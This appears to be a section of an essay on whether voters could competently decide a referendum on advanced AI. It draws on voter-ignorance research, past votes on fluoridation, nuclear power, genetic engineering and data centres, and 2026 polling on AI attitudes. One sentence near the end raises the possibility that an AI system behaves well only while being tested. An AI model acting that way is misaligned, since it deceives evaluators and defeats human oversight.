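The calculation changes if the citizen cares about other people. If the right result is worth an average of \$1,000 to each of 50 million inhabitants, the same month of study has an expected value of nearly \$1,700 to the country. So rational ignorance explains why self-interested people don't study, but it doesn't excuse them. Ahlstrom-Vij compares the problem to recycling, where leaving the work to others may be in each person's interest but is still wrong.

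Downs's argument implies that voters will know little, but not which way they will lean. If uninformed voters simply guess, a large electorate may still choose correctly even when most voters know nothing.

### When errors cancel

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Rational Public* (1992). They accepted that individual opinions are often poorly informed and unstable, but argued that much of the error is random and cancels out when a poll or an election adds the opinions together. On this view, the respondents Converse described as answering at random do little to distort the total.

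Suppose 2 percent of voters always choose the correct alternative and the other 98 percent toss fair coins. The coin-tossers split about evenly, so the correct alternative gets 2 + 49 = 51 percent of the vote on average. Among 100,000 voters, that is 1,000 votes above half. The standard deviation of the coin-tossers' total is only about 157 votes, so the correct alternative almost always wins. An electorate in which 98 percent of voters know nothing is therefore about as reliable as one in which every voter has a competence of 0.51.

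Now suppose the uninformed lean slightly the wrong way, and only 48 percent of them vote correctly. The correct side gets 2 + 47 = 49 percent, and in a large electorate it almost always loses. To produce a tie, only one uninformed voter in 98 has to move from the right answer to the wrong one. More generally, if a fraction $i$ of the electorate is informed and always right, the correct side expects to lose once the share of correct votes among the rest falls short of one-half by more than

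$$\frac{i}{2(1-i)}.$$

| Informed voters | Lean that defeats them |
| --- | --- |
| 2 percent | 1.0 points |
| 5 percent | 2.6 points |
| 10 percent | 5.6 points |
| 20 percent | 12.5 points |

An informed fifth of the electorate can therefore withstand quite a large bias among everyone else, while an informed fiftieth can withstand hardly any.

The calculation also assumes that informed voters are always right. If misleading evidence leads them to the wrong answer, the uninformed voters' random votes still cancel out, and the informed minority's mistake decides the result.

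Any influence that reaches the whole country can make voters lean one way, and advertising is an obvious example. In *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Bartels describes a study of a campaign for governor of Texas in which a large purchase of advertising raised a candidate's support by seven points the next day. Two days after that, the researchers could no longer detect any effect. The rise may have been too brief to matter early in that campaign, but an advertiser in a referendum could run ads the day before the vote.

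### Economists and the public

The economist Bryan Caplan tested the assumption of random error in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He used a 1996 survey in which about 1,500 members of the public and 250 economists answered the same questions about the American economy. If the public's errors were random, its average answer should have been close to the economists' average, but on many questions the two were far apart.

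Caplan sorted the differences between the public and economists into four tendencies. The public underestimated the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, cared more about saving jobs than about what workers produce, and was too pessimistic about the economy. For example, the public was much more likely than economists to blame economic problems on technology that displaces workers.

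Caplan tested whether the economists might be the biased ones. They tend to be well paid and secure in their jobs, and they might favour free markets for those reasons or because of their politics. He therefore estimated what members of the public would think if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security, ideology and other characteristics. Most of the gap remained. This is fairly good evidence that self-interest and ideology don't explain most of the disagreement, though it can't rule out that economists learn some shared mistakes in their training.

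His result about jobs would bear on the AI referendum. If voters put too much weight on the jobs a machine destroys and too little on what it produces, they will lean towards "forbid" even when permission is better. But economists are confident that displaced workers find other work because past machines left many tasks that people could still do better. A machine that outperforms experts at nearly everything might not leave many such tasks, and the public's pessimism about technology could then be closer to the truth.

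### Simulating an informed electorate

For most policy questions, no profession can supply correct answers to compare with the public's. Bartels and the political scientist Scott Althaus instead estimated how the same public would vote or answer survey questions if everyone were well informed. Caplan outlines this "enlightened preference" method in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*. Researchers give people a quiz on politics, ask about their policy preferences and record characteristics such as income, age and education. They use a statistical model to estimate how preferences vary with quiz scores among people who are otherwise similar, and predict what each person would prefer with a perfect score.

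The comparison between similar people matters. Imagine an electorate that is half nurses and half engineers, in which 20 percent of the nurses and 60 percent of the engineers get top marks. These are the shares in favour of "permit":

| | Top marks | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nurses | 60 percent | 40 percent |
| Engineers | 50 percent | 70 percent |

In an ordinary vote, "permit" gets 51 percent. If we counted only the people with top marks, it would get 52.5 percent, but three-quarters of those people are engineers. The method instead estimates the share "permit" would get if every nurse voted like the well-informed nurses and every engineer like the well-informed engineers, which is 55 percent.

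Bartels applied this method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Individual votes were about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Many of the errors canceled out, but the national result still differed from the fully informed result by an average of three percentage points. Ahlstrom-Vij quotes Bartels's estimates that incumbents did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with informed voters.

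In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus used American surveys from 1988 and 1992 to study opinions on policy. He found that uneven knowledge makes the public look more progressive than an informed public on some issues and more conservative on others. Ahlstrom-Vij reports that in Althaus's later book, actual and informed opinion differed by an average of 6.5 points. The informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, for instance, but more conservative about the proper limits of government.

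A gap of this size doesn't by itself refute Page and Shapiro, because random errors shrink a majority without reversing it. If 60 percent of a fully informed public would support a policy, and half the actual public answers at random, support will be 55 percent, which is five points lower but still a majority. The more damaging evidence is that Althaus often found a different majority after the correction, including on nearly half of the questions about governance, and that the errors in Bartels's elections favoured particular kinds of candidate.

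Similar studies elsewhere find smaller but still important effects. In simulations listed by Ahlstrom-Vij, one of six Canadian elections would probably have had a different outcome, as would two of six Swedish elections. In his own analysis of Britain's 2016 referendum on European Union membership, he finds an effect of 4.3 percentage points on support for remaining. Leave won with 51.9 percent, so an effect half as large would be enough to decide a vote that close.

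The main criticism of these simulations is that they compare well-informed people with less-informed people and don't test whether learning changes anyone's opinions. People who score well on political quizzes may also be more argumentative, more partisan or more trusting of official sources than others of the same age, income and education. If those traits explain their opinions, giving everyone else the facts would not produce the predicted change. Randomly assigning people to learn about an issue would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to teach them as much about politics as some people learn over a lifetime.

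Some of the estimated opinions are also surprising. In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who notes that Althaus's informed public is more opposed to government services but more supportive of taxation, and that information moves the poor furthest to the right on redistribution. Caplan suspects that political scientists find such results absurd mainly because most of them are left-wing. He may be right, but opposing services while supporting taxes is slightly odd whatever one's politics, and it could mean that the model's estimates reflect something besides knowledge.

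Voters with perfect quiz scores can be wrong too. In a 1988 survey that Bartels describes, a majority of strong Democrats said inflation had worsened under President Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. In 1996, a majority of Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, though it had fallen by more than 90 percent. Bartels writes that such mistakes are often most common among people who are generally well informed. *Political ignorance* (Farrell, 2007) quotes another of Bartels's examples, in which well-informed conservatives were more likely than other conservatives to deny that income differences had grown. People who follow politics closely learn many facts, but also what their side would like to be true. If AI becomes a partisan issue, the people who follow it most closely could make similar mistakes.

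### Do the quizzes test the right things?

The political scientist Arthur Lupia makes the more basic objection that a quiz can show a voter to be incompetent only if nobody could vote competently without knowing the answers. He argues that almost no quiz meets that standard, and that the questions reflect what a small group of academics, journalists and political insiders happen to value. Ahlstrom-Vij quotes him asking what a randomly chosen citizen gains from knowing the name of the Chief Justice.

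Some quiz questions seem to support him. KPBS (2026) reports a Cato Institute survey in which nearly 60 percent of Americans did not identify limiting government power as the main purpose of the Constitution. A libertarian think tank would naturally consider that the correct answer, but the Constitution also created a much stronger national government than the one it replaced, so a historian might well answer differently and be marked wrong.

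Ahlstrom-Vij replies that a quiz question can be useful even if voters don't need to know the answer, just as a doctor can diagnose an illness from a harmless sign. Nobody needs to know that the House of Commons has more than 100 members, but people who follow British politics usually know it, so the question helps to identify them. This is a good answer to the charge that such questions are trivial. His other argument, that quizzes must be measuring a real resource because privileged people score higher, is weaker, because a quiz written by privileged people about their own interests would produce the same pattern.

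The defence also depends on the finding that people who know about one political subject tend to know about others. Researchers established this for parties, institutions and familiar issues. Someone who can name every member of the Supreme Court may not know how a company tests an AI system, and the people who do know may not follow politics. A citizen's score on a civics quiz is therefore weak evidence of whether their competence in the AI referendum is above or below 1/2.

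### Voting by shortcut

Lupia considers voters competent if they choose what they would have chosen with the best available information, even if they use a shortcut such as voting for whatever a trusted party or organisation supports.

Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) tested whether voters can use a shortcut in place of detailed knowledge. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated car insurance measures that didn't divide neatly along party lines. Insurance companies spent more than $65 million on the campaign, some of it through groups that sounded like consumer organisations. Lupia asked voters what the measures would do and which ones the industry supported. On every measure, the votes of poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position differed by less than 2.5 percentage points from those of well-informed voters who also knew it. Poorly informed voters who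 didn't know it differed from the well-informed by 8 to 49 points.

Lupia's scoring gave people some credit for answers they left blank, so a person who ticked boxes at random had almost an even chance of counting as well informed. This probably made the groups look more alike than they were. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers lose a point, the difference for voters with the shortcut rises to between 3 and 8 points, still much smaller than the 11 to 36 points for voters without it. So the result holds, although the shortcut was not quite a full substitute for knowledge.

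In presidential elections, where party labels are the most familiar shortcut, about 70 percent of voters choose the candidate who best matches their own preferences. Bartels takes this figure from the political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk. If each voter had a 0.7 chance of being right and erred independently, that chance would be well above the 0.5 that the jury theorem requires voters to exceed. But Bartels objects that the result depends on whether the other 30 percent make the same mistake. Lau and Redlawsk also took voters' preferences and opinions of the candidates as given, though these can be mistaken too.

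Some shortcuts voters use are bad. In 1976, President Gerald Ford tried to eat a tamale in Texas without removing its corn husk. The political scientist Samuel Popkin argued that this gave Mexican-American voters reason to doubt that Ford understood them. Bartels replies that nobody knows whether this test was reliable, or whether Ford's rival Ronald Reagan would have served those voters better.

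Ballot measures offer voters fewer shortcuts than candidate elections do. Kang (2003) argues that this scarcity, more than ignorance or campaign spending, is the main reason ballot measures confuse voters. Lupia's doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), had already shown that rational voters who lack certain information can vote for the alternative they like least, and that wealthy interests can take advantage of this.

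The insurance shortcut worked because Californians could guess what the industry wanted. Insurers want higher premiums than drivers do, so a measure that insurers opposed was probably good for drivers. Voters didn't need to understand the details if they found out where the industry stood and knew that its interests conflicted with their own.

A similar shortcut could help voters judge who gains from AI. A trade union whose members would lose their jobs has an interest in forbidding the technology, and members who share that interest could sensibly follow its advice. The safety question is much harder to answer this way. Developers and their customers both want to avoid a disaster, but developers may be more willing to risk one for profit, or may believe too easily that they can prevent it. A large developer that asks for strict rules may be sincerely worried, or may want rules that its smaller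 rivals can't afford to follow.

A source's advice is informative only to the extent that it would change with the facts. Suppose developers would support permitting the system with probability 0.9 if it were safe and 0.8 if it were dangerous. Their support should then raise voters' odds that it is safe by only an eighth. Their opposition would be much more informative, since it should halve those odds.

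People can also follow a source whose interests they don't understand if it has been right before. A consumer group with a good record on insurance might be a reasonable guide to the next insurance measure. But no organisation has such a record on an unprecedented technology.

### When it is better to abstain

A voter without a good shortcut can skip the question and leave it to people who know more. In the 1994 Illinois election, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution, although the amendment came first on the ballot. The people who skipped it were already in the polling booth, so the effort of going to vote doesn't explain their choice.

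Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) offer an explanation in *The Swing Voter's Curse*. They imagine voters choosing between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if its cost is low. At least one voter knows the cost. The others think there is a 90 percent chance that it is high, so they favour the status quo. But, as with the strategic juror described earlier, a vote matters only when it changes the result. If all the other uninformed voters choose the status quo, one more vote for it can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative, and only an informed voter who knows that the cost is low would do that. So whenever an uninformed vote for the status quo changes the result, it is a mistake.

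In a committee of three, one member might know whether an AI system is safe, while the other two know only that there is a 90 percent chance that "forbid" is correct. If both of them vote to forbid, the committee is right 90 percent of the time. If one abstains and a coin toss settles ties, it is right 95 percent of the time. If both abstain, the expert decides and the committee is always right. The two uninformed members each have a competence of 0.9, but their votes make the decision worse because they are always wrong at the same time.

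In one of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's examples, 36 percent of citizens always support the status quo and 28 percent always support the alternative. The remaining 36 percent want whichever is better, but only a tenth of them know which one is. If all the uninformed independents abstained, the status quo would win regardless of the facts. So about 8 percent of the electorate, all uninformed independents, vote for the alternative to balance the two camps, and the other 24 percent abstain. The informed independents, who make up 3.6 percent of the electorate, then decide the result. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that in a large electorate, voters who behave this way almost always elect the same winner as a fully informed electorate would.

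This requires a lot of strategic skill, but people seem to have some of it. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), participants who received no useful information adjusted their voting roughly as the theory predicts, though not completely. The argument also applies to people who know something. *Aggregating Information by Voting* allows expertise to vary by degrees, so that every citizen has some reason to prefer one side, and finds that many still do better to abstain.

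However, the argument assumes that informed and uninformed voters want the same thing. Kim and Fey (2005) study an electorate in which the same facts that make an alternative better for one group make it worse for another. They prove that the alternative a minority prefers can then almost surely win, leaving as many as two-thirds of voters dissatisfied. This could easily happen with AI, where engineers might know best whether a system works but also stand to gain from it at the expense of the people who left the decision to them. And since political knowledge is more common among people who already have advantages, widespread abstention would tend to give those people more influence, though abstaining is at least voluntary, unlike losing the right to vote.

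Uninformed voters must also be able to tell who is informed. In the model, informed voters know the truth for certain. In the earlier example, the specialists all relied on one public report. If ordinary voters had abstained and left the decision to them, the majority would have been right only about half the time instead of almost always.

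## How have voters decided on new technologies before?

Voters have decided on several technologies that were new to them, including fluoride in tap water, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If they usually chose correctly, that would be some reason to expect a competent vote on AI. But first we need a way to tell which results were correct. We could check whether a result matched what experts recommended, whether it matched what better-informed voters wanted, or whether things later turned out well. The same result can pass one of these tests and fail another.

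### Fluoride in the water

Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its water on 25 January 1945 to prevent tooth decay. Earlier that month, before any fluoride had been added, residents complained that it gave them rashes. Hundreds of other American towns then voted on whether to do the same. Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, who reviewed the research for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, count 1,009 referendums between 1950 and 1967. Voters rejected fluoridation in 59 percent of them.

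National health organizations recommended fluoridation, so most of these towns voted against expert advice. Surveys found more support for fluoridation among educated people, which suggests that informed voters were more likely to favour it. Later outcomes also support fluoridation, at least for teeth. Studies published between 1956 and 1979 found 50 to 70 percent less decay in the permanent teeth of children in fluoridated towns. More recent estimates range from 18 to 40 percent, probably because people elsewhere now get fluoride from toothpaste and from drinks bottled in fluoridated towns. A town that rejected fluoridation in 1960 therefore missed a larger reduction in tooth decay than it would today.

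The evidence on fluoride's safety is less settled than it once seemed. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride levels above 1.5 milligrams per litre are associated with lower IQ in children. American officials recommend about half that level, and the program did not have enough data to say whether that amount affects children's IQ.

Many opponents also objected that the government should not medicate people without their consent, and research on teeth or IQ can't answer that objection. *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* adds that researchers who take the official view for granted tend to overlook the scientists who opposed fluoridation and the countries that decided differently.

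If fluoridation was the correct choice, though, 41 percent of towns chose correctly. With 10,001 independent voters in every town, nearly 98 percent of towns would have chosen correctly if each voter's competence were 0.51, and only about 2 percent if it were 0.49. To get 41 percent, competence would have to be just under 0.499 in every town, and nearly every vote would have been almost a tie. It is much more likely that competence was well above 1/2 in some towns and well below it in others, because each town had its own campaign.

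Chadwick and colleagues report that proposals in such campaigns often started with a large majority and lost after opponents organized against them. One explanation is that the opponents raised enough doubts to confuse people. Another is that mayors and other local leaders stopped defending the proposal once the dispute became bitter, and voters took this as a sign that something was wrong with it. In that case, voters were using a shortcut, like the Californians in Lupia's study who judged the insurance measures by where the industry stood, but the leaders' wish to avoid a fight gave them no evidence about fluoride.

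Towns voting on fluoridation could at least learn from one another and vote again. By the early 2000s, 48 of the 50 largest American cities had fluoridated their water or approved doing so. A national referendum on AI would have a single campaign, and if it misled voters, they could not look to neighbouring towns that had chosen differently.

Elected bodies approved fluoridation more often than voters did. Between 1980 and 1988, councils and other public bodies adopted it in about three-quarters of their decisions, while voters approved it in 36 percent of referendums. This gap is weaker evidence for leaving technical questions to representatives than it appears, because councils tended to refer the question to voters when it was already controversial. The towns that held referendums were therefore probably harder to persuade.

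### Nuclear power in Austria and Sweden

By 1978, Austria had finished building a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, near Vienna, but had not switched it on. The government of Chancellor Bruno Kreisky asked voters to approve a law that would let the plant start operating. The trade unions and industry supported it, while scientists argued in public on both sides. On 5 November, 50.47 percent voted No, a margin of about 30,000 in nearly 3.2 million valid votes.

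Some of those people may have been voting about Kreisky. According to the Haus der Geschichte Österreich, a museum of Austrian history, he hinted that he might resign if he lost, and members of the conservative opposition then campaigned especially hard against the plant. If about 15,000 people, fewer than one in a hundred of the No voters, voted No to get rid of him and would otherwise have voted Yes, they decided the result.

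Later events don't show whether the Austrians chose correctly. The plant never ran, and it had cost about a billion euros in today's currency by the time its owners gave up on it. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made the decision look wise to many Austrians, but Chernobyl had a very different kind of reactor. Reactors of the same design as Zwentendorf ran in Germany for decades without a catastrophe. Their record isn't conclusive either, because if each plant had a 1 percent chance of a disaster over its lifetime, a handful of them would probably all have run safely. The verdict also depends partly on when it is made, since someone judging the vote today would count the carbon emissions that the plant could have prevented, which few people were thinking about in 1978.

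In Sweden it is hard even to say what the voters decided. After the accident at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island in March 1979, Swedish politicians agreed to hold an advisory referendum, which took place a year later. The ballot offered three options:

| | What it proposed | Share of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | Use the twelve reactors already running or under construction, then phase them out | 18.9 percent |
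| Option 2 | The same, with more effort to save energy and protect poorer households | 39.1 percent |
| Option 3 | Stop expanding and close the six working reactors within ten years | 38.7 percent |

We could say that 58 percent of voters wanted to double the number of reactors in use, since options 1 and 2 both allowed twelve, or that 97 percent wanted to abandon nuclear power, since all three options eventually ended it. CIA analysts took the first view in *Sweden* (1980), a memo written twelve days after the vote. The Swedish parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor, but several still run today. Folkkampanjen, the movement that campaigned for option 3, regards the three-way ballot as political manipulation. We can't judge whether the voters were right without first agreeing on what they chose.

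### Genetic engineering in Switzerland

Swiss voters decide national questions several times a year, and researchers have surveyed them after every vote since 1977. These surveys are especially useful because they ask people what they thought they were voting on.

In June 1998, Swiss voters decided on a "gene protection initiative" that would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified animals and plants. Scientists protested against it in the streets of Zurich and warned that it would ruin Swiss biomedical research. Two days before the vote, Times Higher Education's *Swiss take genes to the polls* (1998) reported that the two sides were about level in the polls, but 66.7 percent voted No.

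Hardmeier and Scheiwiller (1998), in *Analyse des votations fédérales du 7 juin 1998*, found that 65 percent of citizens could say what the initiative was about, compared with 43 percent for a budget measure on the same ballot. But 46 percent found the initiative hard to decide on, compared with an average of 33 percent in earlier votes.

The initiative's opponents ran an exceptionally long and expensive campaign. They called the initiative a ban on genetic engineering and showed photographs of sick people whom genetically engineered drugs had helped. The share of citizens who agreed that genetic engineering makes new treatments possible for diseases such as AIDS and cancer rose from 57 percent in 1992 to 77 percent after the 1998 vote.

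The initiative did consist mostly of bans, and genetic engineering had produced useful drugs, so it is hard to call the campaign manipulative. It may have made voters more competent by telling them about a drawback they had overlooked. It may also have drawn their attention away from what the initiative would have banned. Nearly six in ten voters opposed modifying animals, and almost half of them still voted No. Their views could be consistent, since someone can dislike the idea of modified mice and still want the medicines that come from research on them. But their votes do show that the result was not a general endorsement of genetic engineering, which only 56 percent of voters said they broadly favoured.

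The result agrees with expert advice, though the scientists who gave it had careers at stake. It also agrees with the views of educated voters, since only 27 percent of people with higher education supported the initiative, compared with about 40 percent of everyone else. But Hardmeier and Scheiwiller found that political views mattered more than education, so knowledge may not explain much of that difference. The vote also involved the moral question of whether it is wrong to modify an animal, which cannot be settled by hindsight.

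Seven years later, in November 2005, the Swiss voted on a narrower proposal to keep genetically modified crops and animals out of Swiss farming for five years. The government recommended a No, arguing that an existing law already banned modified farm animals and strictly controlled modified crops, and that a moratorium would only discourage research. The lower house of parliament tied, and its president cast the deciding vote against the initiative (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*). Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups supported it, and it passed with 55.7 percent of the vote.

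Many voters seem to have misunderstood the proposal. *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005* (Hirter and Linder, 2005) reports that 68 percent of voters described it as a general ban on genetic engineering, and only about a third knew that it applied just to farming. But supporters and opponents described it in much the same way, so there is no obvious reason to think that the misunderstanding helped one side more. Yes voters who took it for a permanent ban on all genetic engineering would presumably have accepted a five-year ban on a few crops. Some No voters might have accepted it too, since more than half of them agreed that a pause for thought was sensible.

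### Ticking the wrong box

Some voters voted against their own position by mistake. Hirter and Linder found that 13 percent of the No voters in 2005 had meant to reject genetic engineering but had rejected the moratorium instead. Some of them had university degrees. If they had all voted as they intended, the moratorium would have passed with about 61.5 percent. That estimate is rough because the 13 percent represents only about 28 respondents.

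The same mistake may have changed a result in 1979, when the Swiss voted on an initiative for stricter control of nuclear plants. It lost by 48.8 to 51.2 percent. Année Politique Suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics, reports a survey in which about 15 percent of No voters thought they had voted against building nuclear plants. If only 2.4 percent of No voters had switched, Yes would have had a majority, and if all 15 percent had, Yes would have won about 56 percent. Menzi (2010), in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, calls the outcome a "chance No". We can't be sure the mistake changed the result, because some Yes voters may have made the opposite one. The initiative also needed a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states, and it won only nine of 23 cantonal votes.

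These mistakes can reverse the result when one side makes more of them than the other. Suppose 55 percent of voters hold the correct opinion. If a tenth of the people on each side tick the wrong box, the correct side still wins with 54 percent. If only the correct side makes mistakes, at the same rate, it loses with 49.5 percent. A confusing ballot can mislead many voters in the same direction, because "No" is a natural way to express opposition to a technology. The American Dental Association (2025) mentions the same problem in fluoridation votes, where a "no" sometimes means support for fluoride.

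The problem is easy to fix. A ballot on AI could ask voters to choose between "permit" and "forbid" instead of asking them to vote yes or no on a law.

### When the tests disagree

The 2005 moratorium shows that the three tests can give different results. Voters went against the government's advice, so by that standard they were wrong. But correcting the mistaken ballots would have increased the majority for the moratorium, and Hirter and Linder found that education had no significant effect on how people voted. Later evidence partly supports each side. A Swiss national research programme that ended in 2012 found that genetically modified crops posed no special danger to health or the environment, but also that Swiss farmers would have gained little from them. The moratorium therefore prevented little harm and cost little money. Parliament has extended it several times since, so the dispute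 was probably never only about unanswered scientific questions.

Each test also has its own weakness. Experts can tell voters what a technology is likely to do, but have no special authority on how much risk to accept. And even if voters often agree with experts, the same rate of agreement is consistent with different levels of competence. Suppose experts are right on 80 percent of questions, and the majority agrees with them on 70 percent. If the majority and the experts make their mistakes independently, the majority must be right about 83 percent of the time. But if the majority's agreement with the experts has nothing to do with whether the experts are right, perhaps because it follows whichever side has the better advertising, the majority is right only 62 percent of the time.

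Comparing voters with better-informed voters makes more sense when the dispute is about values, because the aim is to learn what people would choose if they understood the consequences. Lupia used this test for the insurance measures. It can't detect a mistake that informed people share, and it is easy to confuse information with education, as fluoridation warns us. Educated individuals were more likely to support fluoridation, but Chadwick and colleagues cite research finding that middle-class towns were less likely to adopt it than poor ones. The researchers attributed this to middle-class residents being easier to mobilize, which made local politics more contentious.

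Only later outcomes can reveal a mistake that experts and informed voters both made. But outcomes come too late to inform the vote, depend partly on luck, and show what happened under only one of the alternatives. On polling day in an AI referendum, a country could compare the likely result with the opinions of experts and well-informed citizens. A result that matched both could still be wrong if both groups had relied on misleading evidence.

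### The data-centre votes of 2026

No country or American state seems to have voted yet on whether to permit the development of advanced AI. The closest votes so far have been local ones on data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI systems. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures about them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, reports that the side favouring limits won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. That side had also won all six earlier votes that year. According to the magazine Reason, most of the November results were not close.

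Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them. Five were complete bans and twelve were partial bans, some covering only large facilities. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums. In Grove City, Ohio, a development will need the voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or takes over half a million gallons of water daily. Perry, also in Ohio, will require financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax breaks. Voters also defeated 13 measures that favoured data centres, including four that would have rezoned residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 41 measures were not binding.

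Local votes on data centres are about land, water, electricity and taxes. Someone enthusiastic about AI may still not want a huge, noisy building at the end of their street, and someone who fears AI may welcome the tax revenue. A local ban also doesn't stop a company from training an AI system, since it can build in another town. Data centres also do plenty of other work, such as storing photographs and processing payments.

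Forty results out of 41 would be more impressive if each town had judged the same question independently. The towns were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot where a company wants to build or where opponents have already organized, and 21 of the 41 were in Ohio. Voters in different towns had probably also seen many of the same news reports about electricity bills. General unease about AI, which is clear in national polls, may have added to the opposition, so the results have some relevance, but we can't tell from them how much of the opposition was about AI itself.

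Even if every town judged its own interests correctly, the country could still end up with the wrong policy. Suppose 100 towns could each host one data centre. Hosting one harms the town by 2 units through noise, water use and higher bills, but each data centre brings a benefit of 0.1 to every town, including its host. A town that hosts one therefore loses 1.9, so it is right to refuse if it considers only itself. If all 100 refuse, nobody gains anything, but if all 100 accept, each gains 10 and loses 2, leaving it better off by 8. Conversely, if each data centre gave its host 2 units in tax revenue but imposed a risk worth 0.1 on every town, all 100 towns would sensibly accept and each would be worse off by 8.

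## What do the public and experts know about transformative AI?

Pollsters have often asked Americans how they feel about AI, but have seldom tested what they know about it. Whether someone finds AI exciting or worrying can't be marked right or wrong, unlike an answer about the branches of government. It also doesn't show how much they know, since an engineer who understands exactly how a chatbot works may be worried about AI and an enthusiast may have no idea how it works. Most polls therefore can't show whether people who vote against a data centre know a great deal about AI or almost nothing.

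### What people think AI can do now

The closest substitute for a test is asking people what AI can already do, since some answers are better than others. In late 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans. About 75 percent rated AI as at least as good as humans at research, and 44 percent said the same about service and support. These answers are hard to score because "research" could mean finding a fact online or running a laboratory.

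One way to address this is to compare the public with people who ought to know. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic's own staff mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). According to Park's Korean summary of the report (*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, 2026), the survey listed eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. The 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees largely agreed about what AI could already do.

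The similarity between the public's answers and those of the people who build the systems is mildly encouraging, since a badly misinformed public would probably have answered differently. But between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. Two groups can also give the same answers for different reasons. If 70 percent of employees think AI can do a task because they have watched it do so, and 70 percent of the public think so because they have heard that AI is impressive, the two groups will look equally well informed.

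The referendum also depends on things that people don't learn from using a chatbot. Someone who drafts emails with one every day knows how well it writes, but not how its developers test it or whether a system could behave well only during the tests.

### How firm are people's attitudes?

Attitudes toward AI matter even if they aren't knowledge, because many people would vote based on them. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, which can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel, only 3 percent did.

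The table gives two of Roser's comparisons, along with figures from Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, and Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. The last column covers people who gave a middle answer, were unsure or didn't reply.

| Question | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Neither (%) |
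| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned or more excited? (Pew, June 2026) | 52 | 9 | 39 |
| More harm or more good? (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 55 | 34 | 11 |
| A bad or a good thing? (Civiqs) | 44 | 35 | 21 |
| Impact on the world (Civiqs) | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Impact on the country over ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42 | 17 | 41 |
| Impact on society over twenty years (Pew Research Center) | 40 | 16 | 44 |
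| Impact on you over twenty years (Pew Research Center) | 31 | 23 | 46 |
| Impact on society today (Ipsos) | 35 | 10 | 55 |

More people are negative than positive in every row, but the gap depends heavily on the question's wording. In the same Civiqs poll, nearly twice as many people called AI a good thing as said it was having a positive impact.

A referendum has no middle option, so it matters how people in the last column would vote if they had to choose. Quinnipiac's "neither" share is 28 points lower than Pew's, while its negative share is 3 points higher and its positive share 25 points higher. The two polls asked different questions, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many people in the middle lean towards AI when pressed. Pew's ratio of more than five negative answers to each positive one is therefore a poor forecast of how a vote would go.

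The poll closest to the referendum question gives a narrower result. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollster defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Some of these voters might not vote to forbid it, since they may want a government to build it instead or may dislike the project without wanting to make it illegal.

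Polls about extreme risks also need careful interpretation. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Roser reasonably concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but the question didn't measure how large they think it is. Someone can be very concerned about a 1 percent chance of extinction, and might vote differently from someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent.

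Attitudes have also changed. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, with slightly different wording, about twice as many people were concerned as excited. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, a shift that could easily decide a referendum.

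The public does seem to lean against AI, but how strongly is uncertain. Like the result of a vote, the size of this lean doesn't show whether the public is right.

### What people expect by 2030

Anthropic's staff expect AI to advance much further in the next few years than the public does, though the two groups agree about the present. Sacher and colleagues found that 91 percent of the staff who responded, but only 39 percent of American adults, expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also expect it to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

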